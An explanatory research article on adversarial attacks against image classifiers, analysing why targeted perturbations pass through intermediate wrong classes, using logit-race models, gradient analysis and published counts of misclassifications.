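# Why adversarial images pass through other classes on the way to a target class

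## What happens when an image is pushed step by step towards a chosen class?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "container ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose millions of internal numbers have been adjusted to fit labelled example pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that tiny, calculated changes to the pixels could make such a network return a wrong label while the picture looked the same to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the procedure that computes the alteration an attack. The attacker can choose the wrong label in advance. If the attack then changes the picture in small steps, the network sometimes returns a third label along the way, neither the original nor the attacker's choice.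 For example, when a programmer pushed a picture of a panda towards "vulture", the network labelled it "ostrich" in between.

### From pixels to a label

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue at every pixel. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Experiments usually use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of sled dog. Quicker experiments use two smaller collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, ten classes).

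The network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits for an image x as Z(x) = (z₁, …, zₘ), where m is the number of classes. A last operation, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The softmax turns logits of 5, 4 and 2, for instance, into probabilities of about 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. It never changes the order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability and is the prediction. The predicted class does not need a majority, and among 1,000 classes it can have a probability of only a few per cent if every other class has less.

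An attack adds a perturbation r, a list of changes with one entry for each number in the image. Two common measures of its size are the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, max |rᵢ|. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²). The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by 0.007 gives a maximum norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of about 2.7, whereas shifting one number by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both measures. The symbol ε usually stands for the limit on the maximum norm. Its value means little without the pixel scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in some papers and from 0 to 255 in others.

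### Three attacks

A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The search that Szegedy and co-authors introduced is targeted. Given an image x and a target t, they looked for the smallest perturbation that produces the label t:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to: label of (x + r) = t, and every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1

The limits on the pixels form a "box" that keeps the result a legal picture. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

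minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, t), subject to: every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1

The loss is high when the network gives the target a low probability, and the constant c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. A standard optimiser called L-BFGS solves this problem for one value of c. The search then tries other values and keeps the smallest perturbation that still yields t. The result is only approximate, since the loss surface of a neural network has many dips and the optimiser may settle in one that isn't the lowest. The method outputs a single image. The optimiser passes through other images on the way, but these are by-products, and each new value of c produces a new series of them.

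Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up the search for the smallest perturbation in return for speed. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step. Let J(x, y) be the loss for class y, which for most classifiers is −log p_y, so that it grows as the probability of y falls. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises when that value rises. For a small perturbation η,

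J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

Suppose that no pixel value may move by more than ε. The product on the right is then greatest when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. With 150,528 terms in that sum, changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. The formula includes only the source class y, which is the class of the unchanged image, so the step pushes the image away from y without specifying which class to move towards. Carlini and Wagner give the targeted version, which instead lowers the loss for a target class t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

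A gradient computed at the original image describes the network only near that image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore split the step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient each time. In its targeted form the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's loss, J(xₙ, t), at the current image xₙ.
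3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the legal range, then return to the second step.

As a formula:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t)) }

Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, set α to 1 and ran either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was fewer, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability on the clean image, so an image of a dog might end up classified as an airplane.

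In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the same procedure as a case of projected gradient descent, a general method for optimising within limits. After each step, the method moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Under the maximum norm, this is the same as the clipping in the list above. They also start each run from a random point within the allowed distance of the original, which affects where the run ends.

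### The panda and the ostrich

The best-known picture of an adversarial example comes from the 2014 paper. Goodfellow and co-authors took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of that year, labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After they applied a single untargeted step of the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the step changes the 32-bit numbers that enter the network but is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication, so the two printed pandas are identical.

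The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has a middle panel, between the images labelled "panda" and "gibbon", that shows the perturbation by itself as coloured noise. GoogLeNet labels this noise "nematode" with 8.2 per cent confidence. No mixture of panda and noise received that label in this demonstration, so "nematode" is not a stage on the way from "panda" to "gibbon".

The ostrich example comes from the 2013 paper and used another network, AlexNet. Szegedy and co-authors showed ordinary photographs beside perturbed copies that look identical, along with the magnified differences. AlexNet labelled the originals correctly but labelled every perturbed copy in the figure "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The authors chose the examples at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. For their digit experiments, they define distortion as the root-mean-square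 change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n), with pixels running from 0 to 1. If the ostrich figure uses the same measure, the typical change was under two steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

Neither paper traces a sequence from panda to gibbon to ostrich. The two pictures come from different networks and different kinds of attack. "Gibbon" was the class where one untargeted step happened to land, and "ostrich" was the goal of a targeted search. GoogLeNet might have given the panda some other label at half the strength, and AlexNet might have passed through several labels before "ostrich", but the figures show only the end points, so by themselves they are no evidence for intermediate classes.

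### Intermediate classes and three kinds of path

An intermediate class is any class other than the source and the target that the classifier predicts at some point on the path between them. A class that rises from five hundredth to second in the classifier's ranking and then falls back does not count, because the classifier never predicts it. An untargeted attack that stops at its first success cannot have an intermediate class, because it ends as soon as the classifier predicts any class other than the source.

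Direct records exist, but the two described here are small. Code Words' *Neural networks are magical* (2015), which its author announced that December as *how to trick a neural network into thinking a panda is a vulture*, describes pushing an image of a panda towards "vulture" over 100 steps. For a stretch in the middle, the network, GoogLeNet, labelled the image "ostrich". This was a single run on one image, mentioned as an amusing aside, and the article doesn't test whether other panda images behave the same way. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a ten-step attack that pushed an image of a 1 towards 8. The network labelled it 1 for the first eight steps, 4 at the ninth and 8 at the tenth.

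Both sequences come from iterated attacks, which recompute their direction after each step and produce a new image each time. The path bends because the gradient changes along the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradients along the line to its one-step adversarial copy and found an average error of more than 250 per cent. An attack that follows the current gradient will therefore soon leave its initial line. Its path also depends on where it starts. When Mądry and colleagues restarted untargeted attacks from many random points around the same image, the runs reached very similar losses, but their final images lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Two iterated attacks on the same photograph can therefore pass through different third classes.

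A straight path adds a fixed perturbation r to an image x at increasing strength a, so its images are x + a·r. Goodfellow and colleagues traced one for a handwritten 4 and plotted all ten logits, which were nearly piecewise linear. Goodfellow describes a similar line through a picture of a car, from minus ten to plus ten times the perturbation.

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) shows that a straight path away from an image can pass through many unrelated classes. Starting from a picture of an airplane, Fort computed one perturbation P such that ResNet50, an ImageNet network, gave five different labels at strengths P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P. The labels were classes 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555, which were plainly not chosen for resemblance. Between the whole-number strengths, the same five classes filled the line without gaps. A picture of a container ship went through ten such classes. For the same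 network, Fort also found a straight path with a single wrong class, using a perturbation that turned a picture of a merganser, a kind of duck, into "nematode" at every strength from P to 60P. That label held until about 160P. Fort searched for these directions on purpose, so the results show that unrelated classes can follow one another on a line, but not how often this happens when an attacker aims only at the last class.

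The remaining kind, interpolation, blends two pictures in changing proportions, (1 − λ)·x₁ + λ·x₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. Some attacks use it. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) describes a method that uses only the network's labels, not its gradients. Random noise almost never produces a chosen label, so the method finds a starting point by moving in a straight line from the source image towards any image of the target class. Halfway along, the picture is a visible double exposure. If a network gives a blend of a dog and a car some third label, that may be because of how the blend looks. This explanation hardly applies when the perturbation is invisible, so evidence from interpolations may not hold for adversarial paths.

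The same image, network and target can thus give different intermediate classes on different paths. The classes found on a single path also depend on how many points someone checks. If Wei and co-authors had recorded only every second step, they would have seen the digit change from 1 at the eighth step to 8 at the tenth and missed the 4 in between. More frequent checks might also have found more classes, because an iterated attack jumps from one image to the next and nobody checks the images between them.

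If a record of the path shows no intermediate class, that means only that none of the sampled points had one. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example from a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. When they moved an approaching plane along a line and sampled the advice at separate points, they got an unbroken stretch of "weak left". Their exact method, which splits the line into pieces on which the network behaves linearly and so covers the points between samples, found a zone of "strong left" inside that stretch. They also found that lines towards one-step adversarial images usually cross more of these pieces than lines in random directions do. The border of a piece need not be the border of a class, but the logits start to change at a different rate there, so coarse sampling is riskiest where there are many borders.

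### Candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for the ostrich is that a perturbation that raises the target's logit also changes all the other logits, and one of them may lead for a while. *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) notes that its own targeted attack sets one class against another without controlling the rest, so a different class may overtake both. This explains why there can be a third class, but not why it should be the ostrich. One possible reason is visible likeness, since male ostriches are black and white, as pandas are. The perturbation might also carry non-robust features of the third class, which are patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and that people may never notice. Another possibility is that the path cuts through a corner of the third class's decision region, the set of all images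 given that label, even though that class has little to do with the starting or target class. Or the network may store its classes in an arrangement that puts ostriches near pandas. The Code Words author offers anecdotal support for this: in a conversation about pandas and dogs, Jeff Dean of Google mentioned "the panda ostrich space" before the author had said anything about ostriches. Several of these explanations could be true together, because likeness in colour may be what brings the two classes close inside the network, but they can be tested in different ways. If colour is responsible, removing it from the picture should change the third class. If the internal arrangement is responsible, distances between classes inside the network should predict which class appears.

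## Why can a third class win before the target does?

In the simplest of these explanations, whether a third class leads for a while, and which one, depends on each class's logit on the clean image and how fast the perturbation changes that logit.

### A race between straight lines

Take a straight path x + ε·r, where ε is now the strength of the perturbation. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, z_k = w_k·x + b_k. Adding ε·r to the image adds ε(w_k·r) to the logit, so each logit is a straight line:

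z_k(ε) = z_k(0) + a_k·ε, with slope a_k = w_k·r

For a neural network, the line is only an approximation. The gradient of the logit at the clean image, g_k = ∇ₓz_k, replaces the weights, so the slope becomes a_k = g_k·r.

The classifier predicts the class whose line is highest. A class k that starts below the source s, but has a greater slope, overtakes it at

ε_sk = (z_s(0) − z_k(0)) / (a_k − a_s)

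The numerator is the source's initial lead over k, and the denominator is the rate at which k closes that gap. A third class j therefore appears between the source and the target t when ε_sj is smaller than ε_st. The target takes the lead later if its line is steeper than j's. If j's line is steeper, the target never leads on this path, however strong the perturbation.

To see the whole sequence, suppose the logits are 10 − 4ε for panda (the source), 6 + ε for gibbon and 1 + 4ε for ostrich (the target).

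| Strength ε | Panda | Gibbon | Ostrich | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 | panda |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 | panda and gibbon tie |
| 1.125 | 5.5 | 7.125 | 5.5 | gibbon |
| 1.67 | 3.33 | 7.67 | 7.67 | gibbon and ostrich tie |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 | ostrich |

If gibbon were not one of the classes, ostrich would overtake panda at a strength of 1.125. At that strength, gibbon, the third class, has a probability of about 72 per cent, so the network would classify the image as a gibbon.

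Gibbon leads for a while mainly because its logit starts high. It would have led even if the perturbation had left its logit at 6, though only from ε = 1 to 1.25. A class can also take the lead because its logit rises steeply. If gibbon were replaced by a class whose logit starts at 3 and rises by 3 per unit of ε, that class would lead from ε = 1 to 2. A high starting logit means that the network already found some evidence for the third class in the clean picture, while a steep slope means that the perturbation supplied the evidence.

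In both cases, a third class wins first if its logit is the highest at the strength where source and target tie. When the source falls as fast as the target rises, they tie at the midpoint of their starting logits, which is 5.5 in the example. Any class that starts above the midpoint and does not fall will therefore win before the target does. A target with a very low starting logit lowers the midpoint, so more classes can start above it. If real slopes are roughly like this, intermediate classes should be most common in attacks on the least likely class, the target that Kurakin and co-authors chose.

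### What the target's gradient leaves out

An attacker might be expected to choose a direction that keeps third classes down. The usual targeted attack does so only weakly at first, as its gradient shows. The attack raises the logarithm of the target's probability, which the softmax formula turns into

log p_t = z_t − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The gradient of the last term is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. Hence

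∇ log p_t = g_t − (p₁g₁ + … + pₘgₘ)

On a clean image the source usually has nearly all the probability, so the expression is close to g_t − g_s, the gradient of z_t − z_s. The third class's gradient has a weight of only p_j. In the example, panda starts with 98.2 per cent, gibbon with 1.8 per cent and ostrich with 0.01 per cent, so the gradient contains −0.982 times panda's gradient and −0.018 times gibbon's. The term that pushes gibbon's logit down stays small until gibbon's probability rises.

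If the perturbation follows this starting direction, r = g_t − g_s, the slope of the third class is

a_j = g_j·g_t − g_j·g_s

The slope is positive when the third class's gradient aligns more with the target's than with the source's, so the pixel changes that raise the target's score relative to the source's also tend to raise the score of class j. A class whose gradient is perpendicular to both has a flat score. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. A steep slope for a third class would therefore be unlikely if gradients were random. Such a slope suggests that the network responds to some of the same pixel patterns for that class and for the target. This overlap may depend on how the class means lie relative to one another.

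The targeted attack in *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* uses only the source and target classes to choose its direction. The direction is proportional to κg_t − g_s, where κ is a safety margin between 0 and 1, and the attack recomputes it at every step. The published procedure also stops as soon as the label differs from the source, so a run aimed at one class can end on another.

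### How recomputing the gradient helps

An iterated attack on log p_t can correct its direction at each step. As the third class j gains probability, its weight in the gradient grows, and the attack starts to push it down. If j has nearly all the probability, the direction becomes g_t − g_j, and the target gains on j at a rate of |g_t − g_j|², which cannot be negative. Unlike a straight path, an iterated attack with small enough steps is guaranteed to put the target first eventually in a linear classifier, if some direction raises the target faster than every other class and the perturbation limit leaves enough room.

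The correction often comes too late to prevent the third class from leading. In the example, suppose that all three gradients have length 2, that panda's is perpendicular to ostrich's, and that g_gibbon·g_ostrich = 1.4 and g_gibbon·g_panda = 0.4. These values reproduce the slopes −4, 1 and 4. Let each step move the image by a tenth of the current gradient. Gibbon's logit rises until the eighth step and then falls, but panda's falls faster. The prediction is panda up to step 11, gibbon at steps 12 to 14, and ostrich from step 15. On the straight path, where each step is a tenth of g_t − g_s, gibbon leads from step 9 to step 16. Recomputing the gradient therefore delays gibbon's lead and shortens it from eight steps to three.

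With longer steps, the attack keeps following a gradient direction after it is outdated. When each step is half the gradient, gibbon leads at the second step and ostrich leads at the third. Ten small steps cover the same nominal distance as the first two of these, but panda was still ahead at that point. A single step of 1.5 times the initial gradient lands on gibbon, and a single step of twice that gradient goes directly to ostrich. Step size affects both how long a third class leads and whether any step lands where it leads.

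The sign operation also changes the slopes. Suppose that ostrich's gradient exceeds panda's by 1 at one pixel and by 0.01 at another, while gibbon's gradient is 0 at the first pixel and 1 at the second. A plain gradient step moves the pixels by 1 and 0.01, which closes the gap between ostrich and panda by about 1 and raises gibbon by 0.01. A sign step moves both pixels by 1, which closes the gap by 1.01 and raises gibbon by 1. The sign step moves pixels that barely affect the gap between source and target as far as the others, and those pixels may strongly affect a third class. Wei and colleagues make a related criticism, that the operation treats all pixels equally even though their gradients differ.

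They also tried single targeted sign steps on an image of a 1. The step reached 8 at a strength of 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and 2 and 3 at 0.3. The targets 0, 4, 5, 6 and 9 failed at every strength from 0.1 to 0.4. These failures are consistent with a race between lines, in which a target whose line is not steep enough may never lead, but the paper does not report which class the network predicted instead.

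The choice of loss decides when the attack turns against the third class. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, one of which is the margin between the target and its strongest rival:

max( max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t , 0 )

The gradient of this loss pushes down only the leading class, so a third class isn't pushed down until it takes the lead. With this loss and steps of a tenth of the gradient, panda and gibbon in the example tie at step 8 and then trade the lead until ostrich passes both at step 14. The log-probability loss pushes down each non-target class in proportion to its probability, so it starts pushing gibbon down earlier but less strongly.

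An attack can also raise p_t instead of its logarithm. The gradient is then p_t·∇ log p_t, which points the same way but is tiny while p_t is tiny. For a loss that behaves like this, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image, compared with 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A method that follows the raw gradient therefore barely moves at first, while one that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same steps with either loss. Carlini and Wagner compared losses by success rate and final perturbation size, and did not report third classes.

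### Do real logits behave like this?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains the best-known plot of such a race. It shows the ten logits for a handwritten 4 as ε, which scales the perturbation, varies, and each curve consists of straight stretches joined at bends. The network gives the correct label only in a narrow band around ε = 0, and wrong labels hold over wide ranges of ε, as we would expect from competing lines. But the perturbation was untargeted, so the plot can't show a third class winning before a target.

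An appendix to the same paper nearly states the mechanism. To produce images that a network mistakes for a chosen class, the authors started from random noise and took one step along the gradient of that class's probability. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time on average, with 100 per cent for frogs and trucks but only 24.7 per cent for airplanes. They warned that success might fall with more classes, because the step would be more likely to raise the probability of another class by accident. Their warning concerned only noise images, and they did not test it on a larger set of classes.

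Carlini and Wagner looked at the target's logit along the straight line between an image and its finished adversarial copy. They called it "mostly linear", with a correlation above 0.9 for the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A logit with that correlation can still bend noticeably, and they did not test the other logits, which determine whether a third class wins first.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested the crossing formula directly in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. They computed each logit's slope from gradients at the clean image, for an untargeted perturbation, and divided each gap between the top logit and a rival by the difference in their slopes. The smallest result predicts the perturbation strength at which the label first changes. For one image, the linear predictions closely matched the true logits at small strengths and predicted the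 first crossing well. Across the MNIST test set, predictions were accurate for images that needed only a small perturbation and less accurate for the others. Predictions still correlated strongly with the true strengths when each image's slopes were replaced with averages over the whole dataset. In these attacks, then, the starting logits contained much of the information about when the label would change.

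They carried information about the new label too. In more than 95 per cent of successful fast gradient sign attacks with ε below 50, on the scale from 0 to 255, the runner-up on the clean image was the first class to catch the leader. It would be a mistake to expect the same rate on targeted paths. An untargeted attack follows the gradient of −log p_s, which is

−(1 − p_s)·g_s + the sum of p_k·g_k over all other classes k

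An untargeted attack raises the other classes in proportion to their probabilities, so it favours the runner-up. In the panda example, it would push gibbon up with about 150 times the weight it gives ostrich. A targeted attack doesn't favour the runner-up this way, so the runner-up's only remaining advantage is its higher starting probability.

Cubuk and colleagues included one targeted attack, a single sign step towards the least likely class. The share of images that the network misclassified because of the attack grew roughly in proportion to ε for untargeted attacks (exponents of 0.9 to 1.3), but roughly with the square of ε for this one (exponents of 1.8 to 2.5). They counted every wrong label as an error, whether or not it was the target. Since the target starts as the lowest-ranked class, many of the errors at small ε may have been third classes, but we can't tell from the error rates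 alone.

For the attack that turned a 1 into an 8 by way of a 4, Wei and colleagues printed the logits of all three digits at each step.

| Step | Logit of 1 (source) | Logit of 4 | Logit of 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 788 | −697 | −507 |
| 1 | 490 | −430 | −318 |
| 2 | 329 | −288 | −339 |
| 4 | 228 | −99 | −617 |
| 8 | 94 | −47 | −443 |
| 9 | −119 | −2 | −57 |
| 10 | −148 | −34 | −11 |

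The 4 started 190 points below the target, the 8, but it gained 267 points in the first step while the target gained 189, and it was ahead by the second step. This could happen partly because, at each step, the attack changes the pixel that best combines a rise in the target with a fall in the sum of all other classes. That sum can fall even when the 4 rises, if the source falls by more.

Extending the first step's score changes as straight lines gives the right order but the wrong timing. The score for 4 would reach the score for 1 after 2.63 steps, and the score for 8 would reach it after 2.66, but the label actually changed at the ninth step. On these lines, the 8 would also never pass the 4, which it did at the tenth step. Part of the mismatch is due to the attack, which sets a new pixel to full brightness at each step, so its path is neither straight nor smooth. In a simpler experiment,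 Wei and colleagues applied one fixed untargeted perturbation to an image of a 1 at three strengths. The network classified the image as a 1 at 0.05, a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. This would happen if the score for 7 started higher than the score for 8 but the score for 8 rose faster.

### How many leaders would chance produce?

These cases involve only a few images, so it helps to know how many intermediate classes random lines would produce. A null model can illustrate this, though it does not describe any real network. In the model, each of 1,000 classes has a starting logit and a slope, all drawn independently from normal distributions. The source is the class with the highest starting logit, and the target is the class with the largest slope, which eventually has the highest logit.

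The count becomes a geometry problem if we plot each class as a point, with its slope on the horizontal axis and its starting logit on the vertical. The convex hull of these points is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them all. Only classes at its corners can lead, and each edge represents one change of leader. Strengths of zero or more correspond to the upper-right quarter of the hull, which by symmetry contains a quarter of the edges on average.

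According to *Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics* (2009), Rényi and Sulanke showed that the average number of edges on the convex hull of n normally distributed points approaches 2√(2π ln n). For n = 1,000 this gives 13.2, but the formula is accurate only for very large n. The correction terms in *On sequences of convex records in the plane* (Godrèche and Luck, 2024) lower the figure to about 11.5. A quarter of that is 2.9 changes of leader, or 3.9 leading classes, of which about two are neither the source nor the final winner.

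The number of leaders depends only weakly on the number of classes, and a million classes would give 5.3. It depends more on how the starting logits and slopes are distributed. If both are uniform within fixed limits, so that the points fill a square, Godrèche and Luck's formula implies about 5.5 leaders for 1,000 classes. A similar race appears in evolutionary theory, where the lines represent the growing populations of competing genotypes. In *Exact solution of a model of time-dependent evolutionary dynamics*, Sire, Majumdar and Dean gave the lines evenly spaced starting points and random speeds. They found that when very high speeds are rare enough, the average number of lead changes among N competitors grows as ½ ln N, or about 3.5 for 1,000 competitors.

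If the logits followed random lines, an intermediate class would therefore be unsurprising. This random-line model is partly realistic about starting logits, since Cubuk and colleagues found that small gaps between the top logits of trained networks are distributed much like gaps between independent random numbers. It is less realistic about the source and the target, because a confidently labelled image starts with an unusually high source logit and the attack gives the target's logit an unusually steep slope.

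In another invented example, the source starts at a logit of 10 and the target at 0, and the other 998 classes have starting logits and slopes with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the source falls and the target rises by 10 per unit of strength, they tie at ε = 0.5 with a logit of 5. The best of the other classes has typically reached only about 3.6, so no third class leads. If the rates are 3 instead of 10, the source and target still tie at a logit of 5, but not until ε = 1.67, when the best of the others has typically reached about 6.3 and leads. A third class is more likely to lead when the attack closes the gap between source and target slowly, because its side effects on the other classes grow larger before the tie. The null model's count of two therefore applies to unfocused perturbations, and a good gradient attack might produce fewer.

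### Where the lines bend

If each class's score changes linearly along a straight path, each new leader must have a larger slope than the one before, so a class that loses the lead can never regain it. This prediction is easy to check. An attacker who controls the slopes can still make many classes lead once each in a chosen order, as Fort did.

Real networks sometimes break this rule. The collision-avoidance network that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined went from "weak left" to "strong left" and back again along a single line. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) met a related problem in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* when they looked for the smallest strength at which a one-step perturbation fooled two ImageNet networks at once. The adversarial images on one line may fall into several separate intervals, so they tested strengths in steps of 0.1 instead of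 using a quicker binary search, which works only if the perturbation keeps fooling both networks at every greater strength.

The logit lines bend partly because many networks consist of units that switch on or off as their input changes, and each switch can alter the slopes of all the logits at once. Large steps make the error worse, and *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* gives this as the reason its attack takes small steps. The paper also names the allowed range of pixel values as a limit. Once a pixel is fully black or white, pushing it further has no effect, so it stops contributing to every slope. In a network made of linear pieces, the logits follow exactly straight lines between bends. After a bend the slopes change, and gradients taken at the clean image may predict the wrong class as the next to have the highest logit.

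## Which wrong classes do perturbed images land in?

No study appears to have counted the intermediate classes across many pairs of source and target classes. Researchers who test an attack usually keep only the last image and check whether its label is wrong. Those who save the whole path may still not check which labels appeared along it. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded all 20 steps of an untargeted attack on 3,000 small pictures of clothing for each network. It compared the loss, the change in the gradient's direction from step to step, and the step at which the label first became wrong, but none of these measures identifies the wrong class.

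Several studies have counted which wrong classes perturbed images end up in. These counts make it possible to test whether images tend to end up in classes that started with a high logit, and to estimate roughly how unusual a label like "ostrich" is.

### The first wrong label on a second network

The largest count comes from experiments on transfer, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one network and tries it on another. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) used seven ImageNet networks in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. Five (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other two were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The researchers kept only the 19,025 photographs that all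 seven networks classified correctly, about 38 per cent of ImageNet's validation set.

For each photograph, they picked a random target class and ran an iterated attack against one network. After every step, they gave the current image to the other six networks and checked whether any label had changed. They saved the images with the smallest perturbations that changed a label. If the attack failed within its allotted steps, they tried another target, up to five times per photograph.

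In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial images. They made 173,549 with projected gradient descent, using 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 38 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and 115,695 with Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each image, they checked where the fooled network had ranked the wrong class on the clean photograph. That class had ranked second or third in 59.6 per cent of cases, and between second and fifth in 71.1 per cent. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the shares would have been 0.2 and 0.4 per cent.

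This is the closest thing to a count of intermediate classes. The attack was moving towards a target, and the paper calls a transfer untargeted when the second network's label is neither the source nor the target. The earlier paper counts any change of label, so the total may include a few images that did reach the target. Because the researchers saved the smallest perturbations, the label is roughly the first wrong one that the second network gave. The targets were random, so they can't explain why this label was so often among the top predictions for the clean image. A high starting logit can explain it, since such a class needs only a small perturbation to become the top prediction.

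However, the tally leaves out the network under attack. The attack followed that network's gradients, so the target's logit should rise faster on it than on the other six, giving the target a better chance of passing the source before the runner-up does. The perturbations were also large. Under the same limit, noise or a change of contrast altered at least one network's label for 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs. Some of the counted errors may therefore come from general damage to the picture and have little to do with the direction of the attack.

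### How closely related the wrong classes are

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged in a tree, from broad groups such as "organism" down to single breeds of dog. Ozbulak and colleagues used the tree to measure how many errors stayed within the source class's group. The table compares some of their results with the share expected if errors were spread evenly across all other classes.

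| Source group | Classes in group | Errors within the group (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Errors among the 2nd to 5th choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0 | 40.9 | 72.8 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 75.7 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 | 71.3 |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9 | 2.6 | 70.5 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3 | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Vehicles | 66 | 56.2 | 6.5 | 75.0 |
| Structures | 57 | 41.8 | 5.6 | 72.1 |
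| Devices | 125 | 33.7 | 12.4 | 68.7 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 63.8 |

A perturbed image is more likely to land in a large group of classes by chance, because the group contains more wrong classes. Even so, perturbed images of dogs were usually classified as other dogs, and those of birds as other birds, far more often than chance would produce. The paper concludes that many of these errors are plausible confusions, but it leaves open whether an error that lands in a very similar class should count as a success for the attacker.

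Mechanisms are the exception. Their errors stayed within the group hardly more often than chance, yet almost two thirds still went to one of the network's top choices for the clean image. The network's ranking therefore predicts the wrong class more reliably than WordNet's grouping does. This may be because WordNet groups mechanisms by function, and things with similar functions can look different.

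The pattern also varies between networks. For pictures of organisms, 86.8 per cent of AlexNet's errors were among the second to fifth choices, compared with 70.8 per cent for ResNet-50, 62.0 per cent for the larger vision transformer and 55.6 per cent for the smaller one. For birds, the smaller transformer's share was only 41.1 per cent. That is still about a hundred times the chance rate, but more than half of the wrong labels came from outside the top five.

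### Wrong labels on the attacked network

In *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) counted the wrong labels assigned by the same network that supplied the gradients. They tested two untargeted attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, on three networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the logits as linear functions of the image and moves the image towards the nearest boundary, so we would expect it to favour classes whose logits start close behind the original class's.

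With the fast gradient sign method, 41.1 per cent of ResNet-50's wrong labels were the class it had ranked second for the clean image, and 73.9 per cent were among the classes it had ranked second to fifth. For AlexNet, the shares were 29.9 and 58.2 per cent. With DeepFool, ResNet-50's shares rose to 65.8 and 92.1 per cent. By chance, 1.1 per cent of wrong labels would be among the classes ranked second to fifth.

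These figures support the idea that a high starting logit matters, but there are two reasons for caution. The networks classified only 47 to 54 per cent of the clean images correctly, so the leading class probably had only a small lead on many images. ResNet-50's DeepFool percentages are all multiples of 1/38, so the DeepFool results may rest on few images.

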